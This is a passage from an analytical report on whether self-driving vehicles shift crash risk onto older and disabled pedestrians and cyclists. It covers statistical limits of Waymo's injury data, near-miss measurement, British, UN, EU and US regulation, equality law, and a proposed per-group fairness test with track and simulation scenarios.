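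In other cases, the automated vehicle was barely involved. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) is about a woman who was pushing a cart across a Los Angeles street. According to Waymo, another car hit her, swerved into the opposite lane and then hit the Waymo.

A federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a similar case in Miami Beach in July 2026. A Waymo had stopped when a car making a U-turn struck a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The narrative doesn't record the cyclist's age or whether they had a disability.

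The federal data label that crash as one between a Waymo and a cyclist. Waymo's comparison would probably count a similar crash, because the company included an earlier one in which a riderless minibike tumbled into its vehicle's path. So the Waymo may have hit nobody in some of the comparison's 16 pedestrian and cyclist crashes.

A well-documented case can show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes why it happened, but not how often it happens or whether human drivers fail that way more often. The public also hears about some kinds of cases more than others. An incident involving a toddler on a crossing makes the news, but one in which an 80-year-old steps back onto the kerb because a car edged forward probably does not.

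### How large a rise could the totals hide?

Waymo's vehicles had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians, which limits how many could have involved any large group of pedestrians. Older people made up 10.9% of the British pedestrian casualties described earlier. If the same share applied in Waymo's cities, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes with older pedestrians in 271.3 million miles.

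If Waymo had raised that risk by half, it would have had about 15 such crashes on average, and the chance of seven or fewer would be under 2%, even if it had never injured a younger pedestrian. If it had doubled the risk, the chance would be less than one in a thousand. If older people's risk had not changed, the chance would be about one in five. The total therefore makes a large rise for older pedestrians improbable, but it is still possible that their risk has not fallen. That would require nearly all the victims to have been older, which is unlikely, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

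The same calculation gives much weaker limits for smaller groups. The table shows the highest risk ratio that fits the data at 95% confidence, assuming one victim per crash.

| Group's share of pedestrian injury crashes with human drivers | Expected crashes | Highest ratio if all seven victims belonged to the group | Highest ratio if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10.9% (older people, from British data) | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
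| 5% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 15.5 | 4.0 |

If wheelchair users accounted for 1% of these crashes, human drivers would have injured about one wheelchair user over the whole distance. Waymo could be four times as dangerous to them and still have injured none by chance. For older people, the police reports could be enough to rule out any rise in injury crashes. They would do so if no more than three of the seven victims were 65 or over, provided the British share is about right.

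The limits are looser for cyclists, who had nine crashes against an expected 65, a smaller reduction than for pedestrians. The total alone can rule out a rise in a group's risk only if that group makes up more than about 26% of cyclist injury crashes, compared with about 16% for pedestrians.

Serious injuries matter most for frail people, and the evidence on them is even thinner. In the invented example, serious injuries overall would have to fall by at least 94% to guarantee that older and disabled people were no worse off. Waymo's reduction of 95% just passes that threshold, but it rests on three crashes, and the true reduction could be as small as 85%. If older and disabled pedestrians and cyclists suffered 6% of serious injuries, as in the example, human drivers would have seriously injured about 3.5 of them over the same distance. If all three of Waymo's crashes involved that group,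 the group's risk ratio could be as high as 2.5.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

All these limits are averages over the life of the fleet. They combine data from early and recent software, and from quiet suburbs and busy centres, so a new driving profile could be more dangerous for slow walkers for several months without changing the totals much.

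### How many miles would it take?

How far a fleet must drive to reveal a rise depends on how rare the injuries are and how large the rise is. In the invented example, human drivers seriously injure six older or disabled pedestrians and cyclists per 100 million miles, and profile A injures nine. Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting that 50% rise, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a fleet that is no worse than human drivers. A common approximation gives the number of injuries to expect at the human rate:

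expected injuries = ((1.645 + 0.842 × √1.5) ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 29

At six per 100 million miles, that takes about 480 million miles. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% that the regulator chose.

Injuries come in whole numbers, so an exact calculation uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. This raises the required distance slightly, to about 502 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would seriously injure 30 people from the group, and 40 such injuries would trigger the alarm. After only 480 million miles, the chance of detecting the rise is about 76%.

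The next table gives the exact results for rises of different sizes. Its last column uses a rate of 3.7 per 100 million miles for older pedestrians with injuries of any severity, as implied by Waymo's human baseline and the British share.

| Rise in the group's risk | Injuries expected at the human rate | Miles needed at 6 per 100 million | Miles needed at 3.7 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 110 | 1.8 billion | 2.9 billion |
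| 50% | 30 | 500 million | 810 million |
| 100% | 9 | 150 million | 240 million |

Waymo has already driven enough miles to detect a doubling of risk for older pedestrians, if someone established the victims' ages. Detecting a 50% rise would take about three times its present mileage. For a group as small as wheelchair users, assumed here to be involved in 1% of pedestrian injury crashes, detecting even a doubling would take more than 2.5 billion miles.

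*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* puts the fleet's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet added roughly 100 million in the following six months. At that pace it would pass 500 million miles in about August 2027. A smaller company might need decades to reach that total, and any company that changes its driving profile has to restart its count to judge the new profile.

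By the time the regulator had an 80% chance of detecting profile A's effect from injury data, the fleet would on average have seriously injured 45 older or disabled people, 15 more than human drivers would have.

### What near misses could add

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so they can reveal a difference sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point about minor events in general. Its 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often low-severity events occurred, although some of the events were simulated and trained operators were on board.

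Suppose human drivers have 100 near misses with older or disabled people for every serious injury, or 600 near misses per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive only about five million miles to reveal a 50% rise in near misses, a hundredth of the distance needed to reveal the same rise in serious injuries. The real distance would be longer, because near misses tend to cluster at the same awkward junctions and so provide less information than independent events.

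The saving depends on near misses leading to injuries equally often for human drivers and computers, which they may not. A fleet with 900 near misses, only one in 200 of which led to a serious injury, would seriously injure 4.5 people, fewer than the human drivers' six. Vehicles that brake late but very reliably could produce that pattern. A fleet with only 500 near misses, one in 50 of which led to a serious injury, would seriously injure ten people.

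The definition of a near miss can also create part of the difference between slow and fast walkers. If it means that a vehicle passes within two seconds of a person's path, someone who spends nine seconds in the road has more chances to be counted than someone who spends five. A stricter measure, such as how hard the vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision, would reduce this problem but miss cases in which the pedestrian prevented the collision.

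The vehicle's own records may omit near misses caused by the most dangerous failures. If the software does not detect a wheelchair user, the car does not brake for her, and if it happens to miss her, the log may show an uneventful drive. Roadside cameras could record such events. They could also record human drivers at the same crossing for comparison, which is necessary because nobody files a police report when a car misses someone.

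NHTSA declined in 2026 to require companies to report near misses, again because of the burden, so only the companies have these data. Even without a human baseline, a company could count its vehicles' near misses with slow walkers on the same streets before and after a software update. This could show within weeks that the update had made the vehicles less safe, though not whether they are safer than human drivers.

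## What do laws and regulators require?

British ministers have come closest to putting a limit on risk transfer into national rules. Under draft principles they published in June 2026, automated vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate" or set a numerical limit, and Parliament has not yet approved it. UN, EU and American rules mostly concern a vehicle's overall safety or its individual faults. Disability law adds duties for public bodies but gives pedestrians few rights against the companies whose vehicles they encounter.

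### The Law Commissions on who bears the risk

In 2018 the British government asked its two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, to review the law on automated vehicles. *Automated Vehicles* (2022) sets out their conclusions. In their consultation, they asked how safe a vehicle must be before it may drive itself. Of the 89 who answered, 24 wanted it to be safer than the average human driver, 22 wanted it to be as safe as a competent and careful one, and five wanted it to match a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault. The other 38 proposed variations or different approaches.

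The Commissions concluded that the choice was political because it depends on which remaining risks the public will accept. They recommended that ministers publish a measurable safety standard, including a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

The Commissions also discussed how risk is distributed. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders had told them that automated vehicles must be safe around everyone who already uses the road. Driverless Futures?, a research project, argued that people may legitimately reject a safety target if the benefits go mainly to those who ride in the vehicles. The Commissions expected the published standard to reflect the principle that existing groups "should not be subject to greater risks than they are now". They suggested it could include metrics to check this for disabled road users. In the invented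 example, profile A would fail such a check and profile B would pass.

The Law Commissions recommended that a company applying to put a vehicle on the road submit an equality impact assessment with its safety case, showing how it had taken account of people outside the vehicle as well as its users. Two British road safety organisations, PACTS and TRL, wanted evidence that a vehicle's sensors can identify pedestrians whatever their age, height or speed. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA suggested a shared database of test scenarios, which could cover how people with guide dogs cross a road. Both proposals would help with the gaps in training data described earlier, provided the regulator sees results for each group separately.

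The review also found that event data recorders, which the EU was about to require in new vehicles, did not at the time register collisions with anything as light as a pedestrian or a motorcycle. UN rules for automated lane keeping required a second recorder to log detected collisions, but did not specify which collisions it had to detect. The Commissions recommended that automated vehicles record the location of every detected collision, which helps investigators only if the vehicle detects that it has hit someone.

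### What the 2024 Act requires

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted many of these recommendations. Section 2 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims, quoted in the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them.

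Neither aim mentions groups of road users. Profile A meets the second, because total serious injuries fall by 44%. Whether it meets the first depends on the test. A careful driver would wait for the woman with the walking frame, so a vehicle that repeatedly failed to wait would not meet it. But if the regulator averaged the vehicle's performance over all encounters, its good record around everyone else could hide the failure. While the bill was going through Parliament, the government of the time promised that the statement would include a principle on equality and fairness.

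The Act creates a sequence of checks. Type approval covers the vehicle's technology, mostly under international rules. Authorisation then establishes whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. After that, the transport secretary must monitor the whole fleet and report on it every year. The law requires "particular regard" to the principles at authorisation, so they guide a judgement rather than set a pass mark. But the Law Commissions explained that regulators who must have regard to statutory guidance of this kind need cogent reasons to depart from it.

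### What people told the government in 2025

The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles between June and September 2025. It suggested that companies give "general consideration to not placing anyone at greater risk" than the overall population. Read literally, that is a far stricter test than the Law Commissions', because it compares a group's risk with everyone else's instead of with that group's own past risk.

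Even profile B would fail this test, because under B older and disabled people suffer five serious injuries per million encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 for all pedestrians and cyclists. The group's rate would have to fall from five to one to match the average, which would fall too. Human drivers also fail the test, and so would a vehicle that hit older and younger people equally often, because older people suffer worse injuries from the same impact.

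The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses the department received, 65 of them from organisations. The department classed 11 of these organisations as safety and road user groups, nine as insurers, seven as developers or manufacturers, and none as disability groups. Some disabled people may have answered as individuals or through other organisations, but nothing in the categories indicates that a body representing them took part.

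Of the 59 respondents who answered the question, about 50 (85%) wanted an equality and fairness principle and about six (10%) did not. Some opponents argued that emerging UN rules already covered equality, so another requirement would add complexity without improving safety. Others thought fairness was unrelated to road safety, or wanted principles that covered all citizens without singling out fairness. The duplication argument is the strongest, but it holds only if the UN rules require results for separate groups.

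Respondents proposed several ways to measure fairness:

- deaths and serious injuries for each type of road user, with the age, disability and other protected characteristics of those involved;
- near misses involving vulnerable people, including sudden braking and swerving;
- how well a vehicle detects and responds to different kinds of road user;
- complaints, and surveys of how comfortable people feel near the vehicles.

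In answer to another question, some respondents suggested checking whether particular groups had changed how they travel because they distrusted the vehicles. That would help to identify the problem in the earlier example, where injuries fell because older and disabled people had stopped crossing.

Several industry respondents said near misses were neither a useful nor a practical measure. Another pointed out that there is usually no comparable figure for human drivers. The missing figure matters when comparing computers with people, but not when comparing one software version with the next.

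The department also asked what evidence existed on safety for people with protected characteristics. Respondents questioned whether vehicles would recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs and people who move in unusual ways. Some said there was little direct evidence, which is consistent with the lack of public tests of commercial systems.

### What would count as "disproportionate"?

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June 2026, sets out ten draft principles. It replaces the separate equality principle with wording in two of them. Principle 6 is that vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes seeking to minimise risk and avoiding a disproportionate increase in it for any group. Principle 7 is that vehicles should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. It lists "older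 adults and disabled people" among those vehicles should be considerate around.

There are at least four ways to read "disproportionate", and they give different verdicts on profile A.

| A group's increase in risk is disproportionate if... | Verdict on profile A |
|---|---|
| there is any increase at all | Fails, because the group's injuries rise from six to nine |
| the group fares much worse than others | Fails, because everyone else's injuries halve |
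| it outweighs the benefit to others | Passes, because the group has three more injuries and others have 47 fewer |
| the company could reasonably have avoided it | Fails, because profile B avoids it at the cost of two more injuries in total |

If the principle covered any increase in risk, the word "disproportionate" would be redundant. But that reading fits the promise to improve safety for all. It also fits the consultation paper's explanation, which is stricter than the principle because the Department for Transport opposes gains that come "at the expense to safety of any groups".

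The fourth reading is closest to how British courts use proportionality in equality law. A policy that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and judges consider whether a less harmful policy would have achieved that aim. The regulator would need to know which alternatives the company had tested and rejected to apply the same reasoning to a driving profile.

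If one group's additional injuries were weighed against the benefit to others, principle 6 would barely limit risk transfer. The more total harm fell, the more extra injuries that group could suffer before they counted as disproportionate.

The verdict also depends on how road users are grouped. If the groups are pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, profile A passes under every reading, because injuries decrease in each group. Principle 7 supports counting older and disabled people separately, but principle 6 does not name them.

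Principle 6 also does not specify the baseline for an "increase", although principle 10 requires comparisons with British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Suppose such drivers would seriously injure four older or disabled people over the same distance, instead of the six injured by drivers in general. Profile B's five would then be a decrease from the present level but an increase compared with careful driving.

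Principle 1 may protect slow walkers more directly than either of the principles about groups, because it requires vehicles to follow the Highway Code. Under Rule 207, drivers should let older pedestrians cross in their own time and not hurry them by revving the engine or edging forward. An examiner can check this on a test track without injury data. A vehicle that rolls forward when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the crossing, as some of Waymo's cars in San Francisco have done, could break the rule even if it doesn't touch anyone.

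### Why the government refused to set a number

The Department for Transport decided against a suggested numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that early fleets would be too small to produce statistically meaningful results in the short to medium term, and that a target set too high could delay the safety benefits. A fair benchmark would also be hard to choose, because danger varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. The government would not know whether a vehicle had met an injury target until after authorising it.

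These reasons are strong for injury targets. In the invented example, a fleet must drive about 500 million miles to give a regulator a good chance of detecting profile A's effect on older and disabled people. Two dozen vehicles, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take more than 500 years to do that.

The arguments are much weaker when applied to measuring a vehicle's behaviour before it is authorised. Without waiting for an injury, a developer can measure how early its software detects a wheelchair user, or how much time it leaves someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second. The Law Commissions asked for a measurable standard, but the draft contains no metrics for any group.

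The government relies on behaviour instead. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be at least that safe and road safety will improve. Two government agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework to assess vehicles for commercial pilots. The approach appeals because examiners and most people already think of careful driving as a set of behaviours. Participants in six public workshops commissioned by the department readily described it that way.

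But a driving test built for people could miss faults that people rarely have. An examiner who sees a learner stop for someone on foot can reasonably assume that the learner would also recognise someone in a wheelchair. An assessor can't safely assume the same of software. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an image model trained on street scenes did far worse with wheelchair users than with other pedestrians. A test drive might not include a wheelchair user unless the assessor deliberately added one.

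Monitoring after authorisation could fill part of the gap, but the department has not yet decided which measures its annual report will use. Police collision records would not be enough, because the British form does not record whether a casualty was disabled.

### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the deadline given in the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. This request is significant coming from a body that represents companies, because vague principles also leave developers unsure what they must prove.

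The UK government does not appear to have published its own response or a revised draft. It plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, and Parliament must approve it before it takes effect. The rest of the framework, including authorisation, should follow in the second half of that year. The detailed authorisation rules are still to come, so the government could still adopt the equality impact assessment that the Law Commissions recommended.

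Companies are already testing in London. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* reports that in June the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, spoke of a pilot scheme "launched last month". CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) describes rides with a person in the driving seat. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) counted a couple of dozen vehicles on test runs in October, all with safety drivers. Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, found them very cautious and saw one stuck in a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way.

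Because a safety driver can take over, these trials cannot show how safely the vehicles would drive around older and disabled pedestrians on their own. If the companies recorded how often the driver has to step in for these pedestrians, the trials could still provide that information.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the national government permits tests of automated vehicles and that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, has no say in them. The government also issues permits for passenger services without drivers, but it needs Transport for London's consent. Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but has not given a date.

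The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex streets. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who questioned the operators' claims. He ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there. The committee also heard about vehicles hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres. It recommended that the government hand over the power to license these services, which would give Londoners more control but not necessarily a better test of risk to particular groups.

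Under the current rules, local authorities can still use consent to influence a service, because they may consider whether it fits their existing policies. Transport for London aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its network by 2041, so it could ask an operator for separate evidence on older and disabled pedestrians. RNIB, the Royal National Institute of Blind People, wants taxi companies to provide clear evidence of safety around vulnerable pedestrians before any public pilot begins.

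A rise in risk to people outside cars would be harder to miss in London's casualty total than in the invented example. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. People outside cars made up 85% of these casualties, so a rise in their risk would show up quickly in the total, but a rise confined to wheelchair users would not.

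### UN and EU rules

The UN's regulation on automated driving systems was still a draft when Britain opened its consultation in June 2026. The Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Manufacturers would also need a safety case, a system for managing safety and a way to monitor their vehicles in service.

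Britain's minimum standard matches this one, partly because the government fears that a higher one would burden developers with extra national requirements and delay the vehicles. The same concern could limit how much detail it adds to principle 6. However, international law leaves it some room to add requirements. Britain must accept technical approvals from other countries in a 1958 UN agreement, but the Law Commissions designed authorisation as a separate national decision about how a vehicle drives. A regulator could ask for evidence on slow walkers at that stage without repeating the technical tests.

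Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. That is one death in ten million hours, or in 200 million miles at an average of 20 mph. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

The figure is a simple population-level threshold that adds all deaths together. A fleet with one death in every 200 million miles would meet it even if every victim were an older pedestrian. It also leaves out injuries that people survive, including the broken hips and head injuries that can end an older person's independence. The regulation's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics does not fix this, because it applies only when harm is unavoidable.

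### American rules

The United States has no federal authorisation process for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection, not driving decisions such as how long to wait for a pedestrian. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA could use that power to catch a fault that total injury figures would hide. If a company's vehicles repeatedly failed to yield to wheelchair users, the agency could treat the behaviour as a defect even if the fleet injured few people overall, much as it investigated Waymos that drove past stopped school buses. But someone would have to notice the pattern first, and the federal crash form has no field for age or disability, whereas children near a school bus are easy to identify in a report.

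States decide whether and how automated vehicles may operate, and their requirements vary. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department, and passenger services also need permits from its utilities commission. Under a state law in force since July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless vehicles breaks a traffic rule.

Every state has a "white cane" law that requires drivers to take particular care around blind people. In California, a blind pedestrian with a white cane or a guide dog has the right of way, and a driver who fails to yield or take reasonable precautions commits an offence. To give blind pedestrians this extra care specifically, an automated vehicle has to recognise the cane, which the research models described earlier almost never did. A vehicle could also comply without recognising the cane if it yielded generously to every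 pedestrian.

### What equality and disability law adds

In Britain, age and disability are protected characteristics under the Equality Act 2010. Section 149 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. The transport secretary must therefore consider older and disabled people when authorising a vehicle, and Transport for London must do so when deciding whether to consent to a service. The duty governs how they reach a decision, so a minister who examined good evidence of a higher risk to wheelchair users and authorised the vehicle anyway might still have complied with it.

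Failing to look for the evidence is riskier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty when it used facial recognition software, because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept secret how the software was trained, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The case concerned police using the software themselves, not a minister licensing a company's product, but it suggests that a minister should not authorise a vehicle without asking how well it detects disabled people, even if the developer calls the answer a trade secret.

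A pedestrian's claim against the company is less promising. The Equality Act prohibits discrimination in providing services to the public. This protects a disabled person trying to book a taxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi is not seeking its service. A court could interpret the Act more broadly, but the Act does not obviously cover driving that is more dangerous for slow walkers.

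People who are hit can still claim compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must normally pay for injuries caused by an insured vehicle while it is driving itself, so a victim does not have to prove a fault in the software. This makes claims easier, but it also means a claim can end without anyone investigating whether the vehicle puts people like the victim at greater risk than others.

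American disability law also focuses on customers and public bodies. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars private transport companies from discriminating against disabled passengers and requires state and local governments to make their services accessible. Disability law can therefore protect pedestrians when a city is at fault. In 2020 a federal court in New York found that the city had broken the law because the great majority of its pedestrian signals gave blind people no usable information.

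The federal law against disability discrimination by states is much harder to apply to a private fleet that a state has merely licensed. Federal regulations forbid a state to discriminate in how it runs a licensing programme, but they exclude the activities of the companies it licenses from this part of the law. Older people who are not disabled have even less protection, because the federal ban on age discrimination in services applies only to programmes that receive federal money.

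No court in either country appears to have decided whether a driving profile can unlawfully discriminate against pedestrians. In Britain, ministers have yet to authorise a vehicle under the 2024 Act, so there has been nothing to challenge under it. To prove that a vehicle is more dangerous for older or disabled people, claimants in either country would need detection rates, braking records and injury figures for each group, most of which only the company could produce.

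## How can a test of fairness be built into a safety evaluation?

An evaluator can calculate the risk to each group separately and refuse to approve a driving profile that makes any group less safe than it is with human drivers. Engineers already have most of the tools, including simulators, test tracks, databases of traffic scenarios and a method for adding up risk, but they normally use them to produce one figure for everybody. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain how these tools fit into the New Assessment/Test Method, a framework that a UN working party is developing. It combines simulation, track tests and drives on public roads with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. The framework leaves the detailed methods to others, so an evaluator could add separate results for older and disabled people without departing from it.

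### The steps, and which of them are new

| Step | Published practice | What a fairness test would add (proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the groups | Broad types, such as pedestrians and cyclists | Groups that older and disabled people help to define |
| Estimate exposure | How often each traffic situation occurs | How often each group is in that situation |
| Set a baseline | Human drivers' overall record | A human rate for each group |
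| Run scenarios | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Slow crossings, mobility aids and adapted cycles |
| Compare | Total risk against human driving | A risk ratio for each group |
| Decide | Positive risk balance or GAMAB | A pass rule that every group must meet |
| Monitor | Safety indicators and incident reports | Injuries, near misses and number of crossings by group |
| Repeat | Continued assessment after software updates | A new test whenever the driving profile changes |

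The choice of groups limits which differences in risk the rest of the evaluation can be used to detect. The evaluator should choose the groups together with older and disabled people, who know about differences that engineers may miss, and should pay them for their help. For example, a wheelchair user could explain how a steep camber slows someone who pushes their own chair. Grouping people by what puts them in danger works better than grouping them by diagnosis. The relevant factors are how long they spend in the road, whether they can see and hear a vehicle, how well software recognises them and how badly an impact injures them. A starting list might have seven groups, though many people belong to more than one: slow walkers, people over 75, users of wheelchairs and mobility scooters, blind and partially sighted people, deaf people, people with dementia or learning disabilities, and older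 or disabled cyclists.

To measure exposure, developers can count how often each scenario occurs in the data that vehicles upload. To divide those counts by group, an evaluator could put observers at a sample of crossings within the operational design domain, during the hours it covers. The hours matter because a fleet that works mostly at night may meet few slow walkers. The counting takes a lot of work. If wheelchair users make one crossing in 500, observers must watch about 50,000 crossings to record 100 of theirs, enough to estimate their share to within about 20%. Interviews would reveal crossings that people have stopped making because a street frightens them, which observers cannot record.

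The human baseline is the weakest part of the test because crash records seldom identify disabled people. For most groups, the evaluator would need another source. Roadside cameras could record how human drivers treat wheelchair users at the same crossings, or volunteers could drive through the same scenarios in a simulator, but neither method measures injuries directly.

Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend testing common scenarios as well as challenging ones. Simulation can cover many variations quickly, but its results need checking on a track or a road. A simulator that gives the planner the exact position and type of every pedestrian is also not enough to test fairness, because it skips perception, the stage at which research software did so badly with wheelchair users. Some runs therefore need to start from real sensor data or put a real wheelchair in front of the vehicle.

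The evaluator then repeats the usual risk calculation for each group, using that group's own exposure, crash probabilities and injury curve, and calculates the group's risk ratio per encounter. Both sides of the ratio must use the same mix of streets, hours and crossings. If a profile fails, the company can change its settings or keep the vehicle away from the places where it failed. Otherwise, the regulator should refuse permission.

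After release, a fairness test can check whether the vehicles still drive as they did in the tests. Koopman and Widen explain that UL 4600 requires companies to track "Safety Performance Indicators" and to use what they learn to reduce new risks. One indicator for fairness could be how often a vehicle brakes hard for someone moving at less than 0.9 metres a second.

Methods for repeating an assessment after a remote software update are still in development. Op den Camp and de Gelder point to CERTAIN, an EU project that runs until 2028. Any change to speed, clearance, accepted gaps, yielding or braking, however small, should trigger a new fairness test. Changing a single number, such as how long the vehicle waits after a pedestrian leaves its lane, could affect slow walkers more than a complete rewrite of the route-planning software.

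### A set of scenarios

The following set is a proposal. It draws on the errors and crossing times described in earlier sections.

| Road user | What the test varies | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Slow walker, with or without a stick or frame | Speeds from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, a late start from the kerb | The vehicle arrives or sets off while the person is still in its lane |
| Wheelchair user | Manual or powered chair, a companion pushing, travel backwards, a stuck front wheel | The software classes the chair as a bicycle or predicts the wrong direction |
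| Mobility scooter user | Speeds from 1 to 8 mph, a canopy or shopping bags | The forecast assumes a pedestrian's pace or a cyclist's |
| White cane user | Facing away from the road, exploring the kerb, veering | The vehicle relies on the person to see it and stop |
| Guide dog user | Dog on either side, stopping suddenly or leading its owner round an obstacle | The software tracks the dog and the person on separate paths |
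| Rider of an adapted cycle | Tricycle, handcycle, recumbent or tandem, a wobble when starting | The vehicle leaves too little room or detects a low rider late |

Any of these people may also be interrupted halfway across, so each scenario needs versions with a pause, a step back and a fall. If the woman with the walking frame stops for three seconds in the road, she needs almost 12 seconds to cross instead of nine. If a vehicle has measured her pace correctly and times its arrival for the ninth second, she will still be about 2.2 metres from the far kerb, in the middle of the vehicle's lane.

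Every scenario also needs a matching version in which a younger adult crosses the same street at 1.3 metres a second without stopping. If the vehicle fails both versions, the street is hard for everyone, but if it fails only one, the evaluator has found a difference between groups. Some runs should include a car behind the automated vehicle, to show whether extra caution for the pedestrian causes rear-end crashes.

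Six speeds, four versions of the crossing (steady, with a pause, with a step back and with a fall), three vehicle speeds, three manoeuvres and two light levels make 432 tests for each kind of road user, or about 2,600 in all. A simulator can run all of them. A track that managed 20 runs a day would need 130 days, so a laboratory would have to choose a sample, perhaps 60 runs over three days. Track tests should use dummies, with wheelchairs and cycles mounted on moving platforms, so that no disabled volunteer is at risk if a vehicle fails to stop.

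### What standards and consumer tests cover

UL 4600 allows a fairness test but does not require one. According to UL, its publisher, the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety, no acceptable levels of risk and no requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. Developers are supposed to consider the effects of biased or incomplete data, including software training data, according to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, an engineering catalogue. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* says the standard also contains long lists of points to consider, and that design teams should add any others that matter for their vehicle. An assessor could therefore ask why a safety case for city streets does not mention wheelchairs. But Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means in it, so a company could still define safety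 by total risk alone.

ISO/TS 5083, from the international standards body ISO, gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems. An assessor should not assume that a company following it has separate results for disabled people. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) names elderly and disabled people, but it concerns the visual signals that automated vehicles display to other road users. A vehicle could display signals that everyone understands and still leave a slow walker too little time to cross.

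Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has the most detailed public model for a track test. Its tests rate emergency braking and similar systems in cars with human drivers, so a good result would not show that a driverless taxi plans its approach to a crossing well. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), laboratories use dummies of an adult pedestrian, a child, an adult cyclist and a motorcyclist. The adult pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, or 1.39 metres a second, and runs at 8 km/h. None of the scenarios includes a wheelchair, a mobility scooter, a cane, a guide dog or an adapted cycle.

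A slow walker can appear in the tests, but only by chance. In 2026 Euro NCAP introduced "robustness layers", small variations on the standard scenarios, and the laboratory selects one at random for each scenario. Under one layer, the laboratory can either reduce the pedestrian's speed by 2 km/h, to 0.83 metres a second, which is close to the woman's pace, or increase it by 3 km/h. When the car is turning, the laboratory can only increase the pedestrian's speed. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), which sets out how to run the variations on a track, gives the layout for a pedestrian at 8 km/h but none for a slow one.

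The pedestrian dummy must stay within 0.2 km/h of its set speed until the car's system reacts, so a run would be invalid if the dummy paused before then while crossing. Laboratories need this rule to be able to repeat each other's results. A fairness test could keep the same precision by programming the dummy to pause at the same point, for the same time, in every run.

Two more layers cover unusual types of road user and unusual appearances, and carmakers supply the evidence for them. Under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), they submit at least three clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies the road user. They may leave out performance figures they consider commercially sensitive, and they do not have to report results by age or disability. A company could submit clips of wheelchair users, but three successes it picked itself cannot show how often its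 system fails.

The reward is also small, since all the robustness layers for pedestrians together are worth one point out of 60 in the frontal collision tests.

Euro NCAP could add wheelchairs to its tests in the same way as e-scooters. According to a question-and-answer page on the website Connected Automated Driving, Euro NCAP could add e-scooters by adjusting existing scenarios once it had confirmed how many crashes involve them and of what type. The 2026 protocol now lists e-scooters as a variation on the cyclist, though carmakers provide the evidence and laboratories do not test them on the track. If Euro NCAP requires similar crash data before adding wheelchairs, it may wait indefinitely for good figures.

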